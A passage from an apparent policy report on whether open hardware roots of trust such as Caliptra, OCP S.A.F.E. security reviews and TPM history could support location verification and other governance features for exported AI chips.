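A much smaller group makes the major decisions. CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides, also titled *Caliptra*, describe a technical committee of the four founding companies that settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each company has one vote, three must agree to a change, so any two can block it but one alone cannot. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use the Caliptra trademark.

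It is unclear whether this voting rule still applies. The project's web page does not state it and refers to a charter for details, so the 2025 slides are the latest known account. Many more companies now take part, including Intel, Marvell, Samsung and NXP, and the founders may have changed the committee to reflect that.

Under the 2025 rule, chip sellers would have more power over Caliptra than they have on OCP's Steering Committee, where they would need allies to stop a specification. A location-verification feature would need support from at least three of Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia, so the two chip sellers, AMD and Nvidia, could block it together.

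*Caliptra Contributing Process*, by Whitehead of Microsoft and Trippel of Google, explains how a proposal reaches the committee. A contributor can submit a small change as code. A large change, such as a new hardware component or a new set of commands, needs a public proposal that covers its purpose, the alternatives, a test plan and a timetable. The proposal must also name a person or team to maintain the feature. The contributor may start building before the committee decides, but the project will not accept the code without approval. Reviewers then run the tests and sign off on any change that is critical to security.

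Location verification would probably count as a large change if it needed its own command. A research group could write the proposal but would have to find engineers willing to maintain the feature for years. Support from a company that planned to ship the feature would help a lot.

The license allows a chipmaker to modify the code without the committee's permission. However, Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* states that manufacturers must pass a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra, and that many combine this with a review under OCP S.A.F.E., OCP's security-review program. A chipmaker that added location verification to a modified copy could therefore lose the right to use the name, which would hurt its business if its customers' contracts called for Caliptra.

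### What Microsoft and Google have asked suppliers to do

The claim that large buyers demand Caliptra comes mainly from SemiAnalysis. After talking with "a few engineers" at the 2022 OCP summit, it wrote that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all computing, networking, and memory or storage controller chips supplied to their data centers. The article doesn't name the engineers, and it describes a plan rather than a contract that anyone had seen.

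The companies' own statements are more cautious. In OCP's 2022 announcement, Google's Partha Ranganathan called Caliptra a block "that all of us can trust", and Microsoft's Mark Russinovich spoke of the need for transparency and consistency. In a post on Microsoft's website, Russinovich and Kelly presented Caliptra as a reusable design for processors and other chips. None of these statements imposed a condition on suppliers.

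The 2.0 specification comes closer, since one of its aims is to define functions that "must be implemented" in the main chip of any device in a cloud platform. But this is a statement of purpose in a voluntary document, and the only commitments the document lists for Google and Microsoft concern chips they design themselves. The reported requirement is plausible, because both companies put years of engineering into Caliptra and would gain from having it in every device they buy, but no known public statement from either company confirms it.

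If such a requirement exists, it would work through ordinary contracts. Suppose Microsoft wants to buy 100,000 network cards. Its request for bids could require every card to contain Caliptra 2.0 and to have passed the trademark audit. The winning manufacturer would sign a contract containing that condition, which would legally oblige it to deliver what OCP's specification describes. Microsoft could test the cards on arrival by sending each one a random number and checking the signed reply. If the cards failed this test, the contract could allow Microsoft to reject the shipment or claim damages.

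If Microsoft made Caliptra a condition of a purchase, the requirement would bind one seller for one order, and Microsoft could waive it if cards were scarce. OCP's specification would still be voluntary for everyone else. But chips take years to design, so manufacturers have to guess what customers will want long before those customers request bids. SemiAnalysis advised chip security engineers to join the Caliptra project, saying that Microsoft and Google would eventually expect it. Such expectations can lead a supplier to add Caliptra before any customer formally requires it.

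Buyers have the most leverage where they can choose among suppliers, as with storage drives. AI chips are a harder case. Nvidia's chips already contain their own security processors, and a cloud company that refused to buy them until the chips included Caliptra might hurt itself more than Nvidia. Google and Microsoft can put Caliptra in the AI chips they design themselves, but they run these chips largely in their own data centers, where smuggling is much less of a concern.

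Buyers also need a reason to make a feature a condition of purchase. Caliptra protects Microsoft and its customers from tampered hardware, so Microsoft can justify the expense. Location verification offers buyers less, so a law such as the proposed Chip Security Act might have to provide the reason.

### Adding location verification to a Caliptra chip

Caliptra already signs random numbers from verifiers, and a location check could time the same exchange. For example, if an exporter sold an AI chip with Caliptra to a data center in Singapore, an export-control agency could run the check from a landmark server in the city.

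The landmark sends a random number to Caliptra through the server's network card and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later.

At the speed of light in fiber, and with the signal making the journey twice, the greatest possible distance is

distance ≤ (10 ms × 200 km/ms) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip on the mainland could not have replied over fiber in time. The agency would not know whether the chip was in Singapore, Malaysia or western Indonesia, but it could rule out mainland China, the destination it cared about. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Taipei would be much less useful, because Shanghai is only about 700 kilometers away. The reply would have to arrive in less than 7 milliseconds to rule out Shanghai, and much faster to rule out the nearest part of the Chinese coast.

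This limit assumes the signal travels through fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so an owner with a fast radio link could be up to about 1,500 kilometers away. A careful agency would use the larger figure. Singapore would still pass the test, but by a smaller margin.

Any delay inside the server makes the estimate less precise. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometers to the fiber limit. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the limit would grow by 2,000 kilometers and the Singapore test would no longer rule out mainland China. The agency could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who had found a faster way to sign could then make the chip appear closer than it is. Some distance-checking protocols avoid the problem by having the device send a quick reply and sign a record of the exchange afterward. Caliptra's designers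 planned for occasional security tasks and did not require the speed needed to process network traffic, so an engineer adding location verification would need to design and test a fast path.

A successful check proves that something holding the chip's private key was close enough to the landmark at that moment. It does not show who was using the chip or what they were computing. The owner could also move the chip the next day, so the landmark would have to repeat the test. A simple relay would not help a cheater. If a decoy in Singapore forwarded the number to a chip in Shanghai, the round trip would add at least 38 milliseconds over fiber.

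It also matters which chip holds the key. Many AI servers combine one company's main processor with another company's AI chips. If only the main processor contains Caliptra, the landmark can locate only that processor, and the owner could remove the AI chips and ship them elsewhere. A control chip like Axiado's has the same limitation. To track an AI chip, the agency needs either a key inside that chip or a connection between it and the chip holding the key that the owner cannot break without being noticed.

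### What an attacker could do with the key

An owner who copied an AI chip's private key could run the chip in Shanghai while an ordinary computer in Singapore used the key to respond in its place. How hard the key is to copy depends on the kind of attack.

Under the 2.0 specification, chipmakers should shield the fuses that hold the factory secret well enough that reading them ruins the chip. That would be adequate protection against this fraud, because an owner who destroys an AI chip to obtain its key no longer has a working chip to smuggle. Encrypting the fuses adds less protection, because the encryption key is built into the circuit design and is the same for every chip of that type. The specification recommends that chipmakers treat such shared keys as having little value, since an attacker can find them by taking one chip apart.

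The more serious danger is an attack that leaves the chip working. An attacker might disturb the power supply at the right moment to make the chip skip a security check, or measure tiny changes in power use while it handles a secret. Caliptra has to include countermeasures against both, but protection also depends heavily on how each chipmaker lays out the physical circuit, which the specification does not cover. Two Caliptra-branded chips could therefore differ considerably in how well they resist attacks by their owners.

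The specification's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. This exclusion is less of a problem for a hyperscaler that guards its own buildings than for an agency worried about smugglers.

The factory is another weak point. If somebody there gave two chips the same secret number, one could respond to checks meant for the other. Version 2.0 reduces the risk by letting a chip generate its own number, but the chipmaker may still supply it from outside. An agency that relied on Caliptra to verify chips' locations would therefore have to trust the chipmaker's factory as well as its design.

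### The flexHEG proposal to extend a root of trust

Petrie and Aarne want a chip to do far more than answer a landmark. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines the guarantee processor and sealed enclosure introduced earlier, and would check whether the AI chip is used according to rules. To avoid designing the processor from scratch, the flexHEG researchers suggest extending Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. The nonprofit lowRISC manages OpenTitan and also helps test Caliptra.

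*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists what the full system would need. The table compares the main items with Caliptra 2.0.

| Needed for flexHEG | Available in Caliptra 2.0 |
|---|---|
| A protected key and secure random numbers | Yes |
| A design that outsiders can inspect | Yes, including the circuit code and firmware |
| A reliable clock | No time service among its listed functions |
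| Access to the AI chip's workload | No, mainly fingerprints of firmware and settings |
| Control over how the chip is used | Control over which firmware starts |
| Updates that several chosen parties must approve | Vendor and owner signatures only |
| Resistance to invasive tampering | Outside the threat model |

The missing clock matters for any rule with a time limit, such as a license that expires after three months. Caliptra itself depends little on the date, and the certificate for its permanent identity expires at the end of the year 9999. Giving Caliptra access to the workload would be a bigger addition than a clock. A processor that counts training operations must read the data or instructions that enter the AI chip, while Caliptra is idle most of the time, waiting for requests.

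Caliptra's small processor core also has far too little computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, as a guarantee processor ideally could. Caliptra would more realistically provide identity and signatures for a larger guarantee processor beside it.

Firmware updates raise a political difficulty. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could stop the AI chip if it did not receive new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. A group of governments might have to approve changes to the rules. Caliptra instead lets the owner decide which of the vendor's versions to accept, and Google and Microsoft would have good reason to defend that right. Extending Caliptra in this way would therefore change who controls the chip, and at least three of the four founders would have to agree if the 2025 voting rule still applies.

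Caliptra's engineers have also tried to keep it small. Kelly warned in 2022 about security technologies "getting compromised by other great ideas from management", because each added function gives attackers something else to exploit. This is a good argument against putting a workload monitor in the same protected block, but it is less convincing against a simple location check. Caliptra has since gained functions for storage encryption and for starting other parts of a server, so its members do add features they find useful.

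Caliptra 2.0 may allow a compromise. It has a second controller beside the protected core, with firmware that each chipmaker can adapt. A chipmaker could run the location-checking software there and use the core only to sign replies. This would probably require less change to the shared design, and OCP could publish a separate specification so that landmarks worked with every brand of chip. The check would depend on the second controller's firmware, but Caliptra could report a fingerprint of that firmware along with the signed reply.

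New hardware would take much longer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading AI chips, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI development. The total is roughly four to eight years from when a manufacturer starts serious work.

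A plug-in part could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne consider the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard server-management card that an operator can replace without changing the motherboard. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized AI system, uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. The card can already read information such as power use, but it sits outside the AI chip's main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

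Whichever part holds the guarantee processor, outsiders need to be able to confirm that the manufactured chip matches the published design. Researchers can search open code for backdoors, but they can't detect a change made at the factory that way. Petrie and Aarne suggest picking chips at random and comparing physical scans with the design. The closest existing checks are Caliptra's trademark audit and the OCP S.A.F.E. reviews that often accompany it, which manufacturers currently go through to satisfy their customers.

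## OCP S.A.F.E.: independent review of device firmware and hardware

Under OCP's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program, outside security firms examine the firmware, and sometimes the circuitry, of data-center devices. Microsoft and Google launched the program with OCP in October 2023. If OCP adopted a governance feature, somebody would have to check that a chip's owner could not switch it off, and S.A.F.E. reviewers already do similar work. But they do it for the companies that buy and sell the devices, and a regulator cannot currently learn from a review whether such a feature works.

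Before S.A.F.E., a manufacturer that sold the same storage drive to three cloud companies could face three separate audits, because each company hired its own experts and had its own questions. Microsoft's Kelly (2023) explained in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that the results typically stayed with the company that ordered the audit, so a smaller buyer of the same drive learned nothing from them.

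Manufacturers also had competitive reasons to keep their source code from outsiders. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), which sets out the program's rules, lists reducing these objections among its aims. A manufacturer now shows its code to one approved firm, and all its customers can use the result. Gabriel Gonzalez of the security firm IOActive describes this as "test once at the source, then reuse the results" in *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*.

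### How a review works

Suppose a vendor wants a new AI chip reviewed before selling it to cloud operators. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the vendor joins OCP and its Solution Provider Program, then chooses a security review provider from OCP's approved list. A customer can request the review, but the vendor picks the reviewer. The framework does not specify who pays, but reviewers market the service to vendors and sign the contract with them, so the vendor normally pays.

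*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the review process at NCC Group, one of the approved firms. The reviewer starts by checking the vendor's threat model, or writes one if none exists. The threat model describes who might attack the chip, what they could reach and what the chip must protect. The vendor provides internal design documents and circuit diagrams, and makes its engineers available for questions. If it provides too little, the reviewer can refuse to issue the report that the vendor needs for OCP's endorsement.

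The vendor and reviewer also agree on one of three scopes, each including the one before it. The table's last column gives hypothetical examples for a chip with location verification.

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | A flaw the review might find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firmware source code, including the permanent code that runs first | A leftover debugging command turns the location check off |
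| 2 | Boundaries between parts of the device | Other software on the chip can use the location key |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attacks | Somebody holding the chip can recover the location key |

A vendor can use different scopes for different parts of a device. The framework's example is a processor whose root of trust gets a Scope 3 review, because it holds a long-term private key, while the main computing cores get Scope 2. Reviewers mainly read code. In Scopes 2 and 3 they also read the code that describes the chip's circuits, according to IOActive, and Scope 3 requires the physical hardware. Kondziela and colleagues describe a Scope 2 problem from their own work, in which a device's unclear boundaries would have let an attacker use either the main system or a new protected area to attack the other.

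The vendor then receives a detailed private report. It lists an estimated severity and a recommended fix for each weakness, along with how many days the reviewers worked and what they could not test. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewers test again and update the report.

The public sees much less. The reviewer prepares a signed, machine-readable "short-form report" that identifies the vendor, the device and the exact firmware version. It lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. IOActive notes that it omits details such as the names of the affected functions. The vendor must publish this report and a description of the review's scope to claim OCP's endorsement.

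The vendor decides whether to publish. If a flaw will take a long time to fix, the vendor can leave it out of the report or delay the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. IOActive tells potential customers that they may choose never to publish, and that they can still disclose embargoed findings privately to cloud companies. Because of the embargo rule, a reader cannot assume that a report lists every flaw the reviewer found, although Kelly's 2023 announcement called the short-form reports "unredacted". The published reports probably also give too favorable a picture of devices in general, since vendors with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

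OCP's endorsement covers one device running one version of its firmware. The framework requires a review of every production version, but later reviews can focus on what has changed. IOActive expects this to reduce code-reading work by 75 to 90 percent, although that is a sales estimate.

The short-form report also contains a digital fingerprint of the reviewed firmware, which buyers can use to check machines already in service. A cloud operator with 50,000 AI chips could request an attestation report from each chip and compare the fingerprint in it with those in the published reviews. Intel planned to demonstrate this use of attestation with the reviews at OCP's October 2023 summit. A regulator could use the same method to check firmware remotely, but a match would not show whether somebody had altered the hardware.

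### The reviewers and the published results

The program started with three reviewers, Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, according to EDACafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security*. By June 2026 it had ten, according to ivision (2026), a technology consultancy that had just become a reviewer.

An OCP technical committee approves each reviewer, based mainly on sample reports. New reviewers have a one-year probation, after which the committee can approve them for one to three years at a time. OCP can suspend a reviewer for poor work or a conflict of interest. A reviewer may not be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells vulnerabilities. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E* lists only Google and Microsoft employees for the program, so large buyers have considerable influence over it.

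OCP's program pages give no total for published reviews. Early ones included a review of an SK hynix storage drive and a trial report on AMD's Instinct MI300X, an AI chip. AMI (2025), a firmware company, links to two 2024 reports on its products. Without a total, it is hard to judge how much of the equipment in AI data centers has been reviewed.

### Two reviews: Caliptra and PUFrt

Microsoft, which had helped design the shared root of trust Caliptra, hired NCC Group to examine it in August and September 2023. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), the review covered three parts of the version 0.9 firmware: the permanent code that runs first, the small program it starts, and the services that Caliptra then offers to the rest of the chip.

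Microsoft set nine objectives for the review, including looking for ways around the firmware checks and ways to drop a firmware fingerprint from the chip's record without leaving a trace. The reviewers also checked whether secrets stayed in memory after use and whether the countermeasures against physical attacks were sound. All of this would matter to an agency that relied on Caliptra for location verification, because its evidence would be reliable only if the chip's key and firmware record were.

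NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before publication. This is good evidence that a S.A.F.E. review can find real problems. The timing was also useful because version 1.0 was still months away. NCC Group had been helping OCP develop the program since May 2023, so it was not a complete outsider, but given the 26 findings, it does not appear to have been lenient.

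The results apply to a design that has since changed a lot. They don't cover version 2.0 or any manufacturer's finished chip.

A more recent review comes closer to physical hardware. PUFsecurity, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chip-memory company eMemory, sells PUFrt, a block of circuitry that generates and stores a chip's secret identity. Chipmakers can combine it with Caliptra, which needs such a secret. PUFsecurity (2026) announced in October that PUFrt had received "OCP S.A.F.E. approval" after a Scope 3 assessment of its resistance to physical attacks. It added that ASPEED, which makes server-management chips, already uses PUFrt in products with Caliptra.

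This is the vendor's own account, in a press release that does not name the reviewer or describe any findings, so a reader cannot tell whether the testers found no weaknesses or found some and accepted the fixes. The word "approval" shows only that PUFsecurity completed the process. OCP lists a product as approved after it receives the reviewer's report, so a buyer should be able to look to OCP for more detail.

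PUFsecurity also holds certificates, which are easier to interpret. One from PSA Certified (2024), an industry certification program, covers a related product, PUFcc. It lists the testing laboratory, the hardware and software versions, and the security level reached. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E222* covers PUFrt's random number source and identifies the federal standard it meets. Each certificate contains a narrow claim that a regulator could put in a rule.

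### What a regulator can conclude from a review

Kondziela and colleagues state that S.A.F.E. does not pass or fail devices. A completed review means that an approved firm examined the device using a common method. A device with serious open vulnerabilities can therefore have a published report and OCP's endorsement.

The language used to describe the program makes this easy to miss. OCP calls reviewed devices "approved". Nuvoton, which makes server-management chips, claimed in ELE Times' *Nuvoton's NPCM8mnx BMC Chip Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Certification* that its review confirmed "the highest standards" of security. Keysight announced that an SK hynix drive had "achieved a high rating" in a Scope 1 review, but Keysight had developed some of the criteria for that rating itself.

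Suppose a government required every exported AI chip to have location verification and a S.A.F.E. review. A reviewer might discover that an owner with ordinary laboratory equipment could copy the chip's private key, which would defeat the location check. The vendor could publish that finding, leave the flaw in place and still satisfy the rule. The regulator would have to read the report and decide for itself how serious the flaw is, probably without seeing the detailed version.

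In January 2026, OCP released security requirements for reviewers to check. S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices) sets minimum requirements for servers, AI chips, storage drives and other equipment. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) lists signed firmware, attestation, protection against a return to older firmware, and a published S.A.F.E. report. Every root of trust must also protect its secrets against physical attacks. Tetrel, another approved reviewer, says that vendors declare their own compliance and reviewers examine those declarations.

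S.O.L.I.D. still does not set a pass mark for S.A.F.E. reviews. When a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes Keysight's review service. Hummel's document states that products need not be free of vulnerabilities and that people will judge case by case whether a flaw is acceptable for a particular use.

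None of the S.O.L.I.D. requirements concerns location, computing use or licenses, but one could conflict with location verification. It requires a device to have an easy way to erase all its confidential data at the end of its life, including private keys and the secret behind its identity. This protects an owner who sells or scraps old equipment. It would also let an owner erase the key that an export-control agency used to track a chip, then claim to have retired the chip. A governance feature would need an exception to this requirement, or a rule that the chip stops working once its key is erased.

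### A review that vendors cannot easily avoid

S.A.F.E. is voluntary, but Microsoft seems to require it before signing one type of firmware, the UEFI programs that hardware makers add. UEFI is standard firmware that runs before the operating system on many computers. Many machines that use secure boot run these added programs only if Microsoft has signed them.

Microsoft announced in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) that, from October 2025, companies seeking this signature would need an annual security audit by an independent firm it had approved. The announcement does not name S.A.F.E., but IOActive and ivision both describe S.A.F.E. as the annual requirement. IOActive says that companies need at least a Scope 1 review every 12 months, or sooner after a vulnerability or a major code change. Both firms sell these reviews, but their accounts agree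 with each other and fit Microsoft's announcement. One common type of boot program is exempt because a separate board already reviews it.

This requirement applies no matter who buys the device, unlike one in a large customer's purchase order. Microsoft controls a signature that many products need, so it can demand a review from companies that will never sell to its data centers. A government could similarly refuse to issue an export license until the vendor provided a recent report. This would make the review compulsory, but the government would still have to decide which results were good enough.

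### What certification of a governance feature would add

A certificate for a governance feature would need fixed criteria, tests of whether the feature resists attacks by an owner with physical access, reviewers the vendor did not choose, and checks on machines already in use. S.A.F.E. partly meets some of these requirements.

The criteria for location verification might include a maximum time for signing a reply and a ban on any command that turns the check off. They would also need a minimum level of protection for the private key, which S.A.F.E. already has a way to measure. IOActive reports that reviewers score hardware weaknesses with JIL, a method from smart-card testing that rates an attack by factors such as the time, skill and equipment it requires. A certifier could set a minimum score and reject any chip below it.

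Testers would have to assume in the physical tests that the owner is the attacker. A S.A.F.E. vendor can choose Scope 1, which has no physical tests. S.O.L.I.D. requires physical protections for the root of trust, and it requires system memory to be encrypted in case somebody with physical access tries to copy its data. But its physical-access rule for the server as a whole covers only attacks through the parts that somebody can reach during normal operation, which on a rack server means the front panel. That is sensible for a guarded data center where the main worry is a dishonest technician, but an owner trying to defeat a location check could take the whole server apart. Kondziela and colleagues reported in 2025 that brief hands-on testing had shown physical attacks on a protected device to be plausible. Scope 3 should therefore be compulsory for certifying any part that holds the key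 or enforces the rule, and testers should be given several chips that they are free to destroy.

The choice of reviewer matters because a vendor can hire a different one after a harsh report. OCP's approval process and the reviewers' concern for their reputations limit this problem but don't remove it. A government could assign reviewers from OCP's list and collect the fees itself. It would also need the detailed report, since the public summary might not explain how an owner could defeat the feature.

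Checks on deployed machines would have to go beyond matching firmware fingerprints, because an owner might leave the approved firmware unchanged and tamper with the circuit that measures the chip's work. Inspectors would need to select machines at random, examine them for tampering and compare them with the version the laboratory tested.

A certificate could also lapse if the vendor failed to maintain the product's security. The testing company atsec says that manufacturers with certificates under EUCC, a European Union cybersecurity scheme, must commit to providing security updates and monitor newly disclosed vulnerabilities, or their certificates may lose validity. A similar duty would be important for location verification, because a method of copying the key might become public years after the chips shipped.

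### The case for S.A.F.E. as it is

Defenders of the program can reply that its founders wanted to give buyers better information about the devices they install, and never meant it to certify anything for a government. IOActive's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 OCP APAC Summit* (2026) argues that independent reviews can find weaknesses before devices ship in large numbers and give customers a concrete basis for confidence. The 26 flaws in Caliptra support the first of these claims.

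A large buyer may also have little use for a pass mark. If a report describes a flaw that an attacker can reach only through a particular port, Microsoft can block the port and use the device safely. An export-control agency can't do this because it doesn't run the data centers where the chips end up, and some of the chips' owners may want to exploit the flaw.

Reviews without fixed criteria may also be faster, which helps when vendors release new firmware often. According to Nuvoton's announcement, the company had completed a S.A.F.E. review of the startup code in its newest chip revision while it was still working toward certification under the federal FIPS 140-3 standard. The previous revision was already certified. This is one vendor's experience, and the two processes examine different things, but requiring a strict certificate before each new version is released could plausibly delay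 security fixes.

Defenders also argue that stricter tests can build on a common method. S.A.F.E. already has approved reviewers who know how to work with confidential source code, and its signed reports identify exact firmware versions. OCP can also tighten the rules for everyone. It added S.O.L.I.D. a little over two years after the launch, and IOActive reports that reviewers must supplement their work with AI-assisted analysis from January 1, 2027. A government that wanted to certify location verification would probably save years by building on S.A.F.E. instead of creating its own testing program.

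Vendors share their source code with S.A.F.E. reviewers partly because they control what happens to the results. If every report went automatically to an export-control agency, some vendors would share less or request narrower reviews, and buyers would lose information they now have. A separate certificate, only for chips that had to carry the governance feature, would avoid much of this problem. The same laboratories could perform the tests, and vendors could continue to get ordinary S.A.F.E. reviews in confidence.

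## Two earlier industry specifications that became requirements: the Trusted Platform Module and telephone wiretapping

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for personal computers, and J-STD-025, a standard for wiretapping telephone calls, both began as voluntary specifications that companies wrote together. The TPM became hard to avoid because the US Department of Defense and later Microsoft made it a condition of doing business with them. J-STD-025 mattered because Congress had already ordered telephone companies to make wiretaps possible, and following the standard was the safest way to comply.

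### How the TPM became a requirement

A TPM stores keys and signs attestation reports for a PC, roughly as Caliptra does for a data-center chip. Microsoft's disk encryption, for example, can keep the disk's key in the TPM, which releases it only if the startup software is unchanged. A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't read the data.

The Trusted Computing Group, a nonprofit consortium whose backers included IBM, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, published version 1.2 of the specification in 2003.

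| Date | Step | Who took it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | TPM 1.2 specification | Trusted Computing Group | None |
| July 2007 | TPM in new defense computers | US Department of Defense | Lost sales for a manufacturer, a written justification for a buyer |
| May 2009 | International standard for TPM 1.2 | ISO and IEC, two standards bodies | None |
| June 2015 | International standard for TPM 2.0 | ISO and IEC | None |
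| July 2016 | TPM 2.0 in new Windows PC models | Microsoft | No desktop Windows on a new model, with some exceptions |
| October 2021 | TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 | Microsoft | The owner stays on Windows 10 |
| October 2025 | End of Windows 10 support | Microsoft | The owner pays for updates, replaces the PC or goes without |

Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the Army had bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPMs that March and was about to require the chip in every new computer. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) then required TPM 1.2 or higher, "where such technology is available", in new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices across the department. Officials who bought a machine without a TPM when one was available had to justify the choice in writing.

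The memo gave "emerging encryption product capabilities" as a reason, so the department was buying the chip partly for software that did not exist yet. Such purchases help any new hardware feature get adopted, because programmers ignore a chip few computers contain and manufacturers leave out a chip no program uses. An export-control agency could not easily use its own purchases to encourage location verification, because other people buy the chips it worries about.

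The consortium obtained international approval after the defense rule, using a fast route that lets an outside organization submit a finished specification. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 1* (2009), publication required approval from at least 75 percent of the national standards bodies that voted. International approval gave the TPM a formal status that governments could cite, but it did not oblige anyone to buy one.

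Microsoft's rules reached far more people. Since July 28, 2016, new models of desktop Windows devices have had to ship with TPM 2.0 switched on, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*. The rule applied to manufacturers and did not affect existing machines. Windows 11 then required owners to have the chip if they wanted to upgrade. In *TPM 2.0*, a post for corporate IT staff on Microsoft's website, Hosking (2024) called the chip a "non-negotiable standard for the future of Windows".

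Microsoft could make refusal expensive because it had stopped supporting Windows 10. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 11 TPM Requirement Is Here to Stay* (2024) lists the business price of continued Windows 10 security updates as $61 per device for the first year, rising after that. A company with 10,000 PCs that lacked the chip would therefore pay $610,000 in the first year to postpone replacing them. According to Microsoft's *End of support for Windows 10, Windows 8.1, and Windows 7*, extended updates are available only until October 12, 2027. The old PCs will still work after that, but they will no longer get security fixes.

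The chip spread more slowly in data centers. Microsoft made TPM 2.0 optional for most uses of Windows Server 2016. When it later announced stricter hardware certification for the next major release of its server software, it noted that the TPM was still optional on servers then shipping. As late as September 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) was reminding buyers that a server's TPM is usually an add-on they have to order. A requirement that covered nearly every new office PC did not automatically extend to the machines OCP deals with.

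The TPM became binding because Microsoft controlled Windows, which PC makers and owners could hardly do without, and had its own reasons to want the chip in PCs. Microsoft also waited until October 2021, by which time manufacturers had been putting TPM 2.0 in new models for five years, so a large share of customers could comply without buying anything.

AI chips have no equivalent of Microsoft. Nvidia's CUDA programming tools are the software that developers find hardest to give up, but Nvidia also sells the chips and would lose customers if it used CUDA to enforce location checks. A hyperscaler can set conditions for its own suppliers, as Google and Microsoft reportedly planned to do with Caliptra, but it can't cut off another company's chips.

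### The objection that the TPM served vendors against owners

Critics in the early 2000s worried mainly about attestation. A music service could require a signed report of the software on a PC and refuse to sell songs to anyone running a rival's media player. The owner could not fake the report because the signing key was locked inside the TPM. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that the technology would move control of the PC from its owner to software and entertainment companies.

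The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a remedy called Owner Override in 2003. An owner physically at the machine could make it sign a report listing any software the owner chose. Malware could not do this, so owners could still use attestation to detect tampering, but companies could no longer use it to dictate what software owners ran. *Trusted Computing* (2008), from the German research institute WIK, describes the proposal as keeping attestation's security benefits while avoiding its risks.

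The consortium did not adopt Owner Override. It said in its design principles that owners would have effective control anyway, because they would decide whether to turn the TPM on and how to use it. David Safford of IBM, one of the founding companies, argued in 2002 that the chip was a poor tool for policing owners because its designers had not built it to resist physical attack, so an owner could extract its secrets.

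Safford's answer was reassuring to PC owners, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to reuse a TPM for governance. Owner Override is also a problem, because a smuggler who could make a chip sign a false firmware report could run altered firmware and still pass a regulator's check. A designer has to choose between letting owners override the chip's reports and letting outsiders trust them.

The promise of owner control later weakened. In August 2013 Germany's federal security agency, the BSI, warned that Windows 8 combined with TPM 2.0 could bring "a loss of control" over the operating system and the hardware, as NDTV reported. The agency added that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. Microsoft answered that PC makers could sell machines with the TPM turned off. Three years later, Microsoft required the TPM to be on in most new models.

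DIN (2014), the German standards institute, tried to stop TPM 2.0 from becoming an international standard. Its comments granted that TPM 1.2 had met the German government's conditions on owner control. They listed what had changed:

- The new chip was on when the buyer received it. DIN wanted it off until the owner made an informed decision to use it.
- The PC's manufacturer decided whether anyone could disable it.
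- Some of the key systems inside the chip were outside the owner's control, and firmware or the operating system could overrule the owner on others.
- A form of attestation that hides which device is replying had become optional.

According to DIN, the consortium's main reason for the new design was to let corporate IT departments manage computers remotely. DIN found this implausible, since those departments already own the machines. It also complained that the fast route gave national bodies too little time to consider a much more complicated document.

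Germany lost the vote on adopting TPM 2.0 as an international standard. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Specification Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2015) lists 23 countries that voted in favor, including the United States, China, Russia and France, but not Germany.

DIN seems to measure control strictly, and many owners of TPM 2.0 machines can still switch the chip off if the manufacturer allows it. But the history supports one fear chip buyers have about location verification. The consortium's assurances described version 1.2, and it had no obligation to repeat them in version 2.0. If OCP published a location check that only the owner could activate, a later revision could drop that condition, and large buyers could ask for the new version.

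DIN also noticed how little the TPM standard requires. A conforming chip may omit many commands unless a separate document for that type of device mandates them, and the standard set no minimum key length. A government that only ordered chips to "comply with" the standard could receive very different products. The same would be true of an OCP specification with many optional clauses. DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026) lists a September 2026 draft of the TPM standard that would replace the 2015 edition.

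### China's separate module

China developed its own chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), and its State Cryptography Administration published a specification in 2007. The TCM works much like a TPM but uses Chinese encryption algorithms. State Council regulations issued in 1999 allowed organizations and individuals in China to use only government-approved encryption products and barred them from using foreign-made ones. PC companies therefore sold many models in China with the TPM missing or disabled, and some fitted a TCM.

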